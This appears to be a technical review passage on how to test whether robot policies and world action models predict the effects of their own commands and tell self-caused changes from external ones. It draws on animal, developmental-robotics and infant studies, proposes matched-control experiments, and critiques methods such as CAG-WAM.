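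With a robot, an experimenter can set the command exactly and feed the network the same images twice, which is impossible with mice. This allows a cleaner test than either replay condition in the animal studies. The policy must keep some trace of its commands, such as a list of recent actions or a stored prediction that depends on them. OpenVLA keeps no such trace, so it can't be tested this way.

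Tang and colleagues disturbed a policy's observations by replacing frames with earlier ones, but they had no matched replay, so the drop in success could have come from either a failed prediction or an unhelpful image. A matched replay requires testing each disturbance with two sets of commands, one that is consistent with the images and one that isn't.

| Disturbance | Images the policy receives | Commands the images contradict | Commands the images fit |
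|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed frames | every image arrives ten steps late | the commands in their original order | the same commands, also ten steps late |
| Frozen camera | one frame, repeated | lift the cup | hold still |
| Cup removed from the gripper | the cup drops out of the hand | keep the gripper closed | open the gripper slightly |

The experimenters record the images once and run the policy on them twice with the same random noise, changing only the log of its commands. For a WAM that accepts commands as input, they would also have it predict the future for each set of commands before the images arrive. In the last row, they should render the fingers in the same position both times, because a visibly open gripper would reveal the command.

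Experimenters should freeze the joint readings along with the camera image. If the joint readings keep changing while the image is frozen, a policy can detect the mismatch without predicting anything from its commands. In a separate run, the experimenters can let the joint readings update while the image stays frozen, to see how much the policy relies on them.

These pairs would still not rule out a unit that, like the neuron in the earlier example, prefers still pictures and responds more strongly when the robot is moving. To rule it out, the test also needs the opposite case, in which the images show the cup rising although the command was to hold still. For all four cases, the table gives that neuron's firing rate and an error signal that is 1 when the images contradict the command.

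| Images | Command | Error signal | Unit that prefers stillness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | lift | 1 | 12 |
| Frozen | hold still | 0 | 6 |
| Cup rises | lift | 0 | 4 |
| Cup rises | hold still | 1 | 2 |

With frozen images, the error signal and the other unit's signal are both higher for the command to lift. With the rising cup, the other unit's signal is still higher for lifting, but the error signal is higher for the command to hold still. This reversal can't come from a preference for certain images, a response to certain commands, or the product of the two. A unit might signal only missing motion, as the mouse neurons seem to, and so pass only the frozen-image half of the test. Experimenters should therefore look for a second group of units that signals unexpected motion before concluding that there is no error signal.

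Measuring the error signal again requires a probe, which could learn something else instead. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad et al., 2026) found that changes to the camera, the gripper's starting position and image noise are often easy to separate in the hidden states of Cosmos Policy and another WAM, DiT4DiT, but much less so in LingBot-VA. A probe that compares disturbed runs with normal ones could therefore succeed by detecting the disturbance instead of the prediction error. The paired design removes this shortcut because the same images appear with both labels. Training the probe on delayed frames and frozen cameras and testing it on the removed cup would then show whether the three disturbances share one error signal. If the probe works only on the kinds of disturbance it was trained on, it may have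 learned particular mismatches between commands and images.

The experiment with mice raised without coupled feedback suggests one more control. Researchers could train two copies of a policy on the same demonstrations, one with the true commands in its action history and the other with commands taken from unrelated episodes. The second copy gets the same images and just as many commands, but it can't learn what the commands do to the images. If the reversing signal appears in both copies, it didn't come from learning the effects of actions.

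## Telling self-caused changes from external ones

A robot may need to know what caused a change even when the change is unsurprising. If a cup slides along a table because the gripper pushed it, the cup will probably stay where it stops. If it slides because the table has tilted, it will probably keep sliding, and a gripper that reaches for its current position will miss.

*Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) describes an early experiment on this problem by the biologists von Holst and Mittelstaedt. They placed a fly inside a cylinder with vertical stripes. When the cylinder rotated, the fly turned its body to compensate. When the fly turned by itself inside a still cylinder, the stripes swept past its eyes in much the same way, but it didn't compensate. The experimenters then rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees, which swapped the positions of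 its eyes. When the fly then turned by itself, it overcompensated and began to spin.

The spinning matters because it distinguishes a fly that subtracts an expected movement from one that switches off its reflex whenever it moves. Both would pass the original test, but only the first would spin after the operation. Suppose the first fly's turn normally moves the stripes by −1, and it subtracts −1, leaving nothing to correct. With its eyes swapped, the same turn moves the stripes by +1. Subtracting −1 now leaves +2, which the fly corrects as if the cylinder were rotating fast. Von Holst called the part of an observation caused by the animal's own action reafference, and the part caused by something outside it exafference.

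### The matched-change test

To run this experiment on a robot policy, an experimenter presents the same sensory change twice, caused once by the robot and once by something else, and compares the policy's hidden states and next commands across the two cases. In the toy world, the two causes are the gripper's push and the conveyor belt.

As with prediction error, a policy needs some trace of its own commands to tell self-caused changes from external ones, so OpenVLA, which keeps none, can't pass this test. If a policy does receive its past commands, its hidden states will differ between the two cases simply because its inputs differ, whether or not it has inferred what moved the cup.

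Two more cases complete the four combinations of push and belt. The table below lists all four, with the values of three signals that a network might carry.

| Push | Belt | Cup moves | Copy of the command | Movement seen | Movement minus command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | still | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | moving +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | moving +1 | +2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

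The top two rows are the matched pair. A copy of the command differs between them, as does the difference between movement and command, but across all four rows only the difference between movement and command follows the belt. A probe for the external cause should therefore give one output whenever the belt moves and another whenever it is still, whatever the robot did. Both command histories fit the images here, whereas in the replay control for prediction error, one of the two commands contradicts the images.

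Behaviour is easier to score when the two causes call for different next commands. After a push, the cup stays where it is, so the next grasp should aim at the cup. On the belt, the cup will have moved another unit by the next step, so the grasp should aim one unit ahead of it. A policy that aims correctly in both cases has distinguished the causes and used the distinction to choose its grasp.

### Robots that predicted their own noise and appearance

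Related experiments come from developmental robotics, a field that builds robots that learn skills by exploring, as infants do. In 2016, Schillaci, Ritter, Hafner and Lara trained a forward model to predict a robot's ego-noise, the sound its own motors make as it moves, from its motor commands and joint readings, so that the robot could subtract this sound from what its microphones recorded.

In one condition described by Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner (2019) in *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures*, the robot moved and the model received the matching joint and motor information. In another, the robot kept still and listened to a simulated robot moving. Subtracting the predicted noise removed more of the sound when the robot itself was moving, because the mismatched information produced larger prediction errors. The overview gives no error values.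 The design is fairly close to a matched-change test because both conditions involve the sound of a moving robot. But any predictor does worse with the wrong inputs, and nothing in the description suggests that the robot acted on the difference.

Lang, Schillaci and Hafner (2018), in *A Deep Convolutional Neural Network Model for Sense of Agency*, tried the same idea with vision and reported the errors. A Nao, a small humanoid robot, moved four joints of its left arm in front of a blue screen. It carried out 500 random commands while its forehead camera recorded 30 frames a second, which gave 23,945 training examples. The network learned to turn four joint angles and four changes in joint angle into a greyscale image of 128 by 128 pixels.

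In each of 20 trials, the robot executed a new random command twice. The first time, only its arm could appear in view, and the second time something else, such as a person's hand, also moved in the scene. The prediction error is the average difference in brightness between the predicted and recorded pictures, over all pixels and frames.

| Trial | Error, arm alone | Error, arm and external movement |
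|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest increase) | 19.5 | 20.9 |
| 16 (largest increase) | 10.8 | 34.0 |
| 18 (highest error for the arm alone) | 27.1 | 30.9 |
| Average of all 20 | 15.3 | 27.3 |

The error rose in every trial, significantly so in 18. In the other two, trials 1 and 18, the arm was so close to the camera that it hid the external movement for more than half of the frames. The individual p-values overstate the evidence, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the test treats them as separate samples. The agreement across trials is more convincing, since an increase in all 20 would occur by chance about once in a million times. A threshold of 20.8, chosen after seeing the results, would also classify 39 of the 40 recordings correctly.

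However, the two conditions aren't matched, because the second adds something to the scene. The network had only ever seen an arm against a blue screen, so a ball lying still on the table would also have raised the error. The experiment shows only that the model can detect something it didn't learn to draw, not that it can tell who caused a movement.

A further problem is that the "motor command" in each training example is the measured change in joint angles from one frame to the next. The network therefore learned what the arm looks like in a given posture. If a person had lifted the robot's arm, the joint sensors would have registered the same angles as if the robot had moved it. The prediction would have been just as good, so a test based on prediction error would have attributed the movement to the robot.

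Lang and colleagues also used the prediction to fill in the parts of the scene that the arm hid. They trained a version of the model to mark the pixels the arm covers, then replaced those pixels with earlier views of the background. A standard circle detector found a red ball in 28% of the original frames and in 76% to 80% of the edited ones. Attenuation has a practical use here, because removing the self-caused part of an image makes the rest easier to see. The detector ran afterwards, so the robot itself didn't use the edited images.

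*Self-supervised Body Image Acquisition Using a Deep Neural Network for Sensorimotor Prediction* (2019) later extended the idea to a larger, more complicated humanoid, a simulated Pepper. The method isolates the robot's visible arm by how well the motor state predicts each part of the image. In *Understanding the sense of self through robotics*, Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska review the wider field and describe an emerging view that suitably layered networks of predictive models can generate key phenomena of the self in robots.

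### A network that learned to attenuate

In the ego-noise and Nao experiments, the designers made the robot subtract its prediction. Idei, Ohata and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle*, asked whether attenuation could appear without anyone building it in.

In one simulation, a robot repeatedly made a random movement and then returned to a fixed posture. It received three joint angles and the position of a red object. The object moved with the robot's hand in the self-produced context and independently of it in the externally produced context. The training data contained 24 sequences for each context, and the robot's movements were the same in both sets.

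The network had sensory areas for the joints and the object, an association area that combined them, and an executive area that could represent the context. At each step it adjusted its internal beliefs to reduce the sum of two terms. The first is the squared error between predicted and received sensations, and the second is a penalty for moving a belief away from its prior, the belief predicted before the sensation arrived. For a Gaussian belief with standard deviation σ, shifting the mean by d adds a penalty of d²/(2σ²). A shift of 0.1 adds 0.5 when σ is 0.1, but only 0.005 when σ is 1. A narrow prior therefore keeps the belief almost fixed, so the area hardly responds to a prediction error.

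After training, the sensory areas responded less in the self-produced context than in the external one (p = 0.008 across ten trained networks), and their expectations were sharper there. During training, their responses first grew in both contexts and then shrank in the self-produced one. Idei and colleagues attribute this to the number of causes the network has to represent. When the object follows the hand, one cause explains both sensations, so the association area can handle it alone. The sensory areas have to do more when the object moves independently.

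Attenuation depended on the weight of the penalty. With a small weight in the sensory areas, the network didn't develop attenuation, even though it had lower prediction errors on the training data than the standard version. A policy that responds equally to self-caused and external changes may therefore still have a forward model.

Attenuation also isn't clear evidence that a network tracks what caused a change. The robot's movements matched across the two contexts, but the object's path didn't. In the self-produced context, the object was always at the hand's position, so a network could identify the context by comparing the two positions, without using the command. A stricter test would record the object's path in a self-produced trial and play it back while the robot made a different movement.

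### Defining a self-caused change by doing nothing

In much of this work, designers remove outside influences during training so that everything the forward model learns to predict counts as self-caused. Wilkins and Stathis object that what counts as self-caused then depends on the training environment. They give the example of a two-legged robot that learned a forward model while walking on flat ground and later used its prediction errors to handle slopes. The model had learned the effect of gravity along with the effects of the robot's steps, so its estimate of the robot's own contribution would be wrong on Mars.

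Their alternative compares each action with doing nothing. If x is the current observation, X′ the next one, and ∅ the action of doing nothing, the self-caused effect of an action a is

δ(a | x) = E[X′(a) | x] − E[X′(∅) | x]

where E is the average over everything that might happen. On the moving belt, a push to the right gives 2 − 1 = 1, as in the earlier comparison of two forecasts. Gravity now falls on the external side, because it acts whether or not the robot moves.

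The method that Wilkins and Stathis propose for learning this can give the wrong split if the agent never does nothing. A network f estimates the change for any action. The external part is f(x, ∅), and the self-caused part is f(x, a) − f(x, ∅). Training adjusts the network until the two parts add up to the change that the agent actually saw. But f(x, ∅) cancels in the sum, leaving only f(x, a), so training corrects the estimate for doing nothing only when the agent did nothing. Suppose a robot always pushes a cup on a still table, and the cup always moves +1. The network could put the external part at 0.7 and the robot's part at 0.3 and still fit every observation exactly. Wilkins and Stathis avoid the problem by assuming that the agent sometimes takes each action, including doing nothing. Robot demonstrations often don't satisfy that assumption, because operators have little reason to sit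 still.

Before scoring a policy's answers, an experimenter also has to define what counts as doing nothing. Wilkins and Stathis suggest the action that uses the least energy. For a robot arm holding a cup in the air, that would mean switching the motors off, and the cup would fall. By this definition, the robot is causing the cup to stay up at every moment. If doing nothing means holding the current position, the same grip has no effect. Either definition is reasonable.

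### The two futures in CAG-WAM

A recent WAM uses a comparison of this kind to train a policy and to correct its commands. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAG-WAM*, start from the fact that a good outcome may owe nothing to the robot's action. They draw a causal graph with these arrows:

- The current observation O influences the action A, because the policy chooses its command by looking at the scene.
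- O and unobserved outside factors U influence E, the changes that the environment makes by itself.
- A influences M, the changes that the action makes.
- E and M together produce the next observation O′, which an evaluator turns into a score Y.

The worrying path is A ← O → E → O′ → Y. Statisticians call it a backdoor path because it connects the action A to the score Y without passing through any effect of the action.

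The cup on a belt shows how much damage it can do. Suppose the belt is running in half of all scenes, and the policy pushes right in nine out of ten scenes with a running belt but in only one out of ten with a still belt. In the logs, the cup moves 1.9 on average after a push and 0.1 after no push, so a push seems to be worth 1.8. The real value is 1. Most of the pushes happened when the belt was already doing part of the work. The standard correction weights the scenes by how common they are overall:

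E[Y | do(A = a)] = Σₒ E[Y | A = a, O = o] · p(o)

Here "do" means that the experimenter sets the action instead of leaving it to the policy. The averages become 1.5 after a push and 0.5 without one, a difference of 1.

From one observation, CAG-WAM's world model predicts a future for each candidate chunk of actions, plus an "environmental future" in which the robot doesn't apply the candidate. The same evaluator scores them all. The causal action gain is the candidate's score minus the score of the environmental future. The scores in this table are invented to show how this works. In the favourable scene the hand is already beside the object, and in the unfavourable one it is far from the sink.

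| Scene | Environmental future | Candidate action | Score | Causal action gain | Score minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.8 | moves slightly away | 0.7 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Favourable | 0.8 | moves far away | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Unfavourable | 0.2 | moves slightly closer | 0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Unfavourable | 0.2 | moves much closer | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

Guo and colleagues train the policy with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that usually compares each candidate with the others sampled at the same moment. The last column shows a simplified version of that comparison. It would encourage moving slightly away from the object, because the only other candidate is worse, and discourage moving slightly closer to the sink. The gain would do the opposite in both cases.

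Subtracting the environmental future gives a useful baseline, but it isn't really what the backdoor argument is about. When all the futures start from one observation, O is fixed, so the backdoor path through it is already closed. A push gives 2, compared with 1 without it, when the belt is running, and 1 compared with 0 when the belt is still. The subtraction takes the same number from every candidate in a scene, so it never changes which candidate ranks highest, only whether training moves the policy towards a candidate or away from it.

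While the robot runs, if the first action chunk has a gain below 0.05, the policy generates a second one, with the predicted futures as an extra input, and the robot executes a blend of 70% of the first chunk and 30% of the second. If the first chunk would move the hand 10 centimetres and the second 20, the hand moves 13. When waiting is the best choice, no action can have a gain above zero, so even a perfect choice triggers a second chunk.

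The gate also depends on how well the evaluator separates failing actions from successful ones. If the evaluator barely separates them, as the released Cosmos Policy did, nearly every gain would fall below the threshold.

#### What the benchmarks measure

| Benchmark | Cosmos Policy (Predict2.5 version) | CAG-WAM |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 71.5% | 74.2% |
| RoboCasa, picking and placing | 55.8% | 60.8% |
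| RoboCasa, drawers | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| RoboCasa, levers | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| LIBERO, four suites | 98.3% | 99.8% |

Cosmos Policy is a natural comparison because Guo and colleagues built their system on publicly available code that includes it. The gains over it are modest, and the largest is five points on picking and placing, where a grasp is most likely to need correcting. In one such case they show, the object slips and the policy recovers only when it can revise its next action.

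These comparisons are between whole systems. CAG-WAM differs from Cosmos Policy in having reinforcement learning, a second attempt at some actions, and the gain, so the scores don't show how much the gain contributed. An informative ablation would keep the whole system and replace the environmental future's score with the group average. If success stayed at 74%, separating the causes would be contributing little to it.

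LIBERO and RoboCasa are also poor benchmarks for testing whether a policy separates self-caused changes from external ones, because they are mostly household scenes in which little moves until the robot moves it. The environmental future is then nearly the same as the present, so the gain measures how much an action improves on the present. A benchmark with conveyor belts, rolling objects or a person who keeps interfering would test the claim more strongly.

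#### What teaches the model a future without the action

The method section describes the environmental future as how the scene would evolve without the candidate action, generated under a different action condition. The gain depends on which recordings are used to train the model to predict this future, but the section doesn't specify them.

A model could use recordings in which the robot holds still while the scene continues to learn what happens when the robot does not act. This would be the right target, but demonstrations contain few such moments. The designer could also give the model a chunk of zero commands, but if the model has rarely or never seen one, its prediction is an extrapolation. A third approach, common in image and video generation, is to leave out the action for a random share of the training examples, so that the model learns to generate a future without that input.

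A model that doesn't receive the action learns the passive prediction. In the toy world, where the robot always pushes right, that prediction is +1. The forecast for a push is also +1, so the gain is 0, and the robot's effect is wrongly attributed to the environment. With a true no-action future, the cup would stay where it is and the gain would be 1. An experimenter can check for this error by running the world model on a still scene, without knowing how the model was trained. If the environmental future shows the cup moving, the model has learned to predict the effects of the demonstrators' usual actions.

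#### Whether the distinction belongs to the policy

In CAG-WAM, the action model proposes action chunks and a separate world model compares the predicted futures. During training, this comparison shapes the action model's weights. A policy trained this way may behave as if it distinguished self-caused changes from external ones, for instance by no longer leaving a good position, without computing anything about the environment when it runs. If the robot used only the action model, the distinction would have been made only during training.

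When the revision step is on, the commands depend on the comparison, so it seems fair to credit the whole system with telling self-caused changes from external ones, roughly as Cosmos Policy can be credited with planning in its planning mode. A stricter experimenter can test the action model on matched scenes, first alone and then with the world model attached, and report both results.

However, CAG-WAM uses this comparison to predict whether an action would make a difference before the robot takes it, while the matched-change test concerns a change that has already happened. The published procedure doesn't include a step that assigns an observed change to a cause. When the cup has moved +1, the system takes the new observation and predicts again. Adding such a step would be fairly easy, since the robot could store both predicted futures and check which one the next image resembles more.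 If the environmental prediction was a still scene and the cup moved without the gripper touching it, the image would match neither future, and the robot would have some evidence of an outside cause.

### Parts of the state that actions can't influence

Theorists of reinforcement learning have formalised a related distinction. Yonathan Efroni and colleagues studied it in work on learning amid exogenous distractors, meaning changes in the observations that have nothing to do with the agent. Alex Lamb and colleagues later worked on recovering the part that matters for control, which they call the control-endogenous state. Both start from a world whose hidden state has two parts: s, which the agent's actions can influence, and ξ, which they can't. Each part evolves by its own rule:

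P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(ξ′ | ξ)

For a robot clearing a table, s might contain the positions of the arm and the cup, and ξ might contain the picture on a television in the background.

An agent can find s with an inverse model, which takes two observations and predicts the action the agent took at the earlier one. The television picture doesn't help predict the action, as long as the agent doesn't choose its actions by watching television. If the designer then compresses the model's representation of each observation as far as possible without losing accuracy, the representation no longer includes the television picture.

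The two observations have to be several steps apart. Suppose a cup can stand at positions 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each push moves it one place. A network might represent positions 0 and 3 by the same code. From observations one step apart, it can still identify every push, because a cup that goes from 2 to the shared code must have moved right, and one that goes from 1 to it must have moved left. Over three steps, a cup that goes from 0 to 3 and one that goes from 3 to 0 have the same start and end codes, but the first push was to the right in one case and to the left in the other. To identify the first push in both cases, the network must give positions 0 and 3 different codes.

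An experimenter can use this to probe a policy by learning s and ξ from the images in logs where the commands vary, then training linear probes to read each from the policy's hidden states. Erasing each part in turn would show whether the commands depend on it, as in the Fast-WAM experiments. Demonstrations are poor logs for this because their commands vary so little that the inverse model hardly needs the later image. Adding small random changes to the commands while the robot runs would fix that.

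Even a perfect split doesn't show what caused a particular change. The cup's position belongs in s because the robot can push the cup, but the belt can move it too. The belt's speed is also hard to place. If it varies and the robot can't affect it, it looks like part of ξ, but it changes where the cup goes, which the formula doesn't allow ξ to do. The usual solution is to move the belt's speed into s, which then contains something the robot can't influence. The split can therefore identify changes that could never be self-caused, such as the television's, but objects that both the robot and the world can move still require the comparison with doing nothing.

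### Cues that give the cause away

A policy could pass a badly designed matched-change test by using a cue that happens to accompany its own actions. The most obvious cue is the gripper, if it is beside the cup only when the robot pushes the cup. The policy could then pass just by associating a nearby gripper with self-caused motion. Painting the arm out of the images helps, but the edited images may be unlike anything in the training data.

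A cleaner solution is to keep the arm in view and compare two runs. In one, the robot commands its arm to push the cup. In the other, its motors are slack and a person or second machine, hidden from the camera, guides the arm along the same path. The images and joint readings match, and only the command differs. The Nao network would respond the same way to both runs because it learned from measured joint changes. So would any VLA that receives images and joint readings but no record of its commands.

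Camera motion causes a similar problem for robots with a camera on the wrist. Every arm movement shifts the whole picture, while a moving belt shifts only the cup on it. A policy can learn to treat a uniform shift as self-caused, which is often right but fails when somebody moves the table. The experimenter can test this by holding the wrist camera still and sliding the table, with everything on it, at the speed that produces the same shift as an arm movement. Using a fixed camera off the arm removes the cue, but it also makes the test easier, and the results don't apply to robots whose cameras move.

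Timing can also separate the two cases, because a robot's own effects follow its commands after a nearly constant delay, while outside events can come at any moment. Georgie and colleagues describe a humanoid that learned this delay from random arm movements and used it to pick out its own body in the camera image. The method looked for regular delays and did not predict what the arm would look like.

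People rely on timing as well. Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999) had participants use the left hand to move a device that touched the right hand. The touch felt more ticklish the longer the experimenters delayed it, and also when they changed its direction. Delay alone can't explain the effect of direction, which suggests that participants also predicted where the touch would go. A robot test can copy both manipulations. The experimenter triggers the outside movement of the cup at the usual delay after a command that couldn't have caused it, such as closing the gripper on empty air. A policy that relies only on timing will treat the movement as its own. A policy that predicts the effect of the command should not, because closing an empty gripper doesn't move the cup.

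## Simulated agents that pass behavioural tests without predicting

Developmental psychologists can't change a command in an infant's nervous system and compare the predictions before and after, so they have had to infer much from behaviour. For years, many took one pattern of kicking as evidence that infants a few months old know they can make things happen. In 2018, Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues reproduced much of that pattern with a simulated infant that makes no predictions.

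### Kicking at a mobile

In the mobile experiment, which dates from the late 1960s, an infant lies under a hanging toy with a ribbon running from it to one leg, so the toy moves whenever that leg kicks. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* describes the standard version, which has three phases. The infant's movements have no effect in the baseline phase, move the toy in the connect phase, and stop working in the disconnect phase. Researchers have treated two changes as signs of a sense of agency, the sense of being the one who causes an event. Infants move more and more during the connect phase, and when the link fails they show an extinction burst, a short surge in movement before they settle down.

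*A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues, 2025) reviews how reliable these findings are. Infants from about two months move more when the link works, and at five to six months they begin to move the connected limb reliably more than the others. *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* reports the same preference at three months, in Tajik infants who had spent most of their lives with their limbs bound in a cradle. Some experimenters add a control group whose toy moves just as often but independently of what the infant does. Those infants move less, so the link matters, not only the sight of a moving toy. The burst is much less reliable, and only some studies find it.

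More kicking doesn't always mean that an infant has noticed that her kicks move the mobile. In *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?*, Kelso describes one infant who doubled her activity but showed no sign of discovering how her behaviour affected the mobile.

### The babybot

The simulated infant, called the babybot, has four limbs, each of which can be in a top, middle or bottom position. At each step, a limb can move up, move down or hold still. The program repeats movements that produced a sensory effect, but has no component that represents what an action will do. The connected limb still came to move more than the others, over roughly the same time course as in infants, but the babybot did not produce an extinction burst. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues concluded that extra movement alone is not evidence of agency, and that the burst deserved more attention.

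Xu and Triesch (2026), in *Infants and Mobiles*, built a similar agent with a simple rule. Each limb starts with a 20% chance of moving at each step. If the toy moves strongly after a limb has moved, that limb's chance goes up by 1%, and otherwise it goes down by 0.5%. If these are percentage points, the leg connected to the toy gains a point every time it moves. An arm never moves the toy, but it sometimes moves in the same step as the leg. While the leg moves 20% of the time, each arm movement changes the arm's chance by 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 points on average, so the agent comes to move the leg more often than the arms.

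Once the leg moves half the time, the same sum gives +0.25, and the arm starts to gain as well. The rule can't distinguish a limb that moves the toy from one that happens to move at the same moment. When the link fails, every movement subtracts half a point, so kicking can only decline.

### Looking for a broken expectation in the brain

If infants predict the effects of their movements, their brains should respond when a movement stops having its usual effect. Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius, in *From Movement to Action*, summarise an experiment that looked for this response in infants aged 3 to 4.5 months. Each infant wore an electrode cap and motion sensors on all four limbs. For two minutes the infant saw a still picture of a mobile. For the next three and a half minutes, moving one of the arms made the picture wiggle and played a sound. Then the picture stayed still again for two minutes.

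The researchers looked for a mismatch negativity, a dip in voltage that follows an unexpected event, 200 to 350 milliseconds after each movement of that arm. They compared the disconnect phase with the baseline. This is a good comparison because the arm moves and nothing happens in both phases, but the infant has reason to expect an effect only in the disconnect phase.

Of 65 infants, 36 completed the connect phase and 22 gave enough clean recordings. Their movements increased while the link worked, as in earlier studies. But the group as a whole showed neither an extinction burst (p = 0.20) nor a mismatch negativity (p = 0.85).

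The researchers then divided the infants by whether their average voltage in that window went down or up. Infants whose voltage went down moved the trigger arm more than the other arm, both while the link worked and afterwards, and had a more pronounced burst in that arm. Overall movement rose by a similar amount in both subgroups during the connect phase, which fits the babybot finding that movement can increase without prediction. Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius conclude that only some infants of this age have built a model of what their actions do.

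That conclusion seems possible but weakly supported. If the voltages were pure noise, half the infants would still show a dip, so the evidence is the link between the dip and the burst. But more frequent or forceful arm movements might change the recording and produce that link without any expectation. The reason for dividing the infants also weakens the conclusion. Earlier work had found that young infants respond to a mismatch with a rise in voltage, which turns into the adult dip between two and six months, so some of the infants with a rise may have noticed the failure too.

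*Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy* cites another study, by Meyer and Hunnius, in which 3-month-olds' brain responses to events they produced differed from their responses to irregular external events. Irregular events are harder to anticipate whoever causes them, so this difference, too, could be due to either the irregularity of the events or who caused them.

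### Whether a burst requires a prediction

Spisak and colleagues built an infant model that does predict. A small neural network receives the current activity of four limbs and the toy's last movement, and outputs 600 muscle commands and a forecast of the toy's next movement. A table records how interesting each level of activity is for each limb. The interest rises to its maximum after a wrong forecast and falls a little after a correct one. The network learns to forecast better and to choose the most interesting movements.

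This model preferred the connected limb and moved more when the toy depended on its movements than when it didn't. Bursts appeared in only some runs. The average over 20 runs showed a burst when the toy responded in proportion to the limb's activity, but not when the toy was either on or off. So a predicting agent may not show a burst, and the lack of one in an infant is poor evidence that the infant doesn't predict.

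When Spisak and colleagues stopped the forecast error from training the network, it no longer learned which limb was connected. They suggest that infants may need prediction too. But the babybot learned the same preference without prediction, so the result shows only that their model needs it. The model's forecast also isn't a forward model in the sense used for robot policies, because the network outputs its commands and its forecast together from the same eight hidden units. An experimenter therefore can't give it a different command and see whether the forecast changes.

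Xu and Triesch's own model comes closer. For each limb it learns how the toy behaves when the limb moves and when it doesn't, and it favours limbs for which the toy's behaviour differs most from its overall behaviour. The model produced a burst only after Xu and Triesch added a term, weighted to match infant data, that makes the agent move a limb more when the result is surprising. The burst therefore came from a rule for responding to surprise, which an agent with an excellent forward model might lack.

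An agent can also produce a burst without any forecast. Suppose it likes to see the toy move 15 times a minute, and its number of kicks k depends on how far the number of toy movements m falls short:

k = 5 + w · (15 − m)

The weight w starts at 0. Reward learning raises it to 1 while kicks are followed by movement, and it halves each minute after kicks stop producing movement.

| Time | w | Toy movements per minute | Kicks per minute |
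|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Connected, after learning | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| First minute after disconnection | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Second minute | 0.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Third minute | 0.25 | 0 | 8.75 |

The number 15 is a preferred amount of movement rather than an expectation, and it stays the same however much the agent kicks. An experimenter can show this by doubling the toy's response to each kick. The agent in the table then slows to about 6.7 kicks a minute, because it needs fewer kicks to reach its preferred amount of movement. An agent that responds to surprise should kick more, at least at first, because the toy has moved further than predicted.

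Xu and Triesch propose a different test, in which the toy moves by itself and stops when the connected limb moves. Their reward-learning agent moved that limb less than its other limbs, while their causal model moved it more. Nobody has yet tried this test on infants. It would rule out an agent that is rewarded by seeing toys move, but an agent rewarded by seeing a toy stop would also pass, so the test depends on knowing what the infant enjoys.

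### A robot that lives with its own interference

The 2016 ego-noise robot predicted the sound of its motors and subtracted it. *Embodiment enables non-predictive ways of coping with self-caused sensory stimuli* (Garner and Egbert, 2022) examined whether a robot with a similar problem would arrive at the same solution without being designed to.

Their simulated robot is a disc with two wheels and two light sensors, one on each side. Its task is to get close to a light and stay there. Each sensor's reading mixes the light s with a disturbance from the motor on the same side:

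reading = 0.5 · ψ(m) + 0.5 · s

Here m is the motor's output, between −1 and 1, and ψ is the rule that turns it into a disturbance. The controller is a network of ten neurons whose activity carries over from one moment to the next. Garner and Egbert gave the network internal access to its own motor outputs so that prediction would be possible.

Garner and Egbert produced the controllers by simulated evolution. In each generation, 50 networks competed in pairs to keep the robot near the light, and a mutated copy of the winner replaced the loser. The first population evolved without any disturbance. Its best network drove the robot backwards when it couldn't see the light and forwards when it could. This keeps the robot near the light because it turns by different amounts in the two directions. Garner and Egbert then started three more runs from that population, each with a different disturbance.

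| Disturbance | Strategy that evolved |
|---|---|
| Close to 1 above half power, close to 0 below it | Stay below half power, or keep one sensor clear and steer by it |
| m², so present at any speed | Run one motor gently, and time the other's surges to coincide with the light |
| A wave that never settles, and speeds up with the motor | Pass the light slowly, and detect the slow change through the fast wave |

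With the threshold disturbance, the left motor's output stayed between −0.42 and −0.32, compared with a typical −0.82 in the ancestor. This slowed the robot and lowered its score. Garner and Egbert note that a network that could subtract the disturbance should have done better because it could have kept its speed. Evolution still produced a robot that avoided the disturbance, probably because this takes a smaller change to the ancestor. From some starting positions, the robot instead circled the light with its left sensor facing it. The right motor then ran fast and flooded the right sensor, but that sensor was facing away from the light.

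With the squared disturbance, the right motor surged just as the light came into the right sensor's view, so the disturbance added to the signal instead of hiding it. The surge drove the robot forwards until the light left the sensor's view, which ended both the signal and the surge.

The wave is the hardest case for the other strategies because it keeps changing even when the motor runs steadily. Suppose the wave adds between 0 and 0.5 to a sensor neuron's input, the light adds 1, and the neuron is fully active whenever its input is above 0.5. With the light in view, the input never drops below 1, so the neuron stays fully active. Without the light, the input falls below 0.5 in every cycle of the wave, so the neuron's activity dips. A fixed setting of the neuron is therefore enough to distinguish the two cases, and the robot's slower passes by the light make this easier.

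When Garner and Egbert removed the disturbance from the robot that had evolved with the squared version, the robot reached the light from only two of twelve starting positions. This shows that the behaviour depends on self-caused input, but it doesn't rule out prediction. A network that subtracted an expected disturbance of 0.3 would also go wrong when the disturbance disappeared, just as the fly with its eyes swapped overcompensated. The behaviour of the motors and sensor neurons is better evidence against prediction, because a robot that avoids a disturbance has nothing to subtract.

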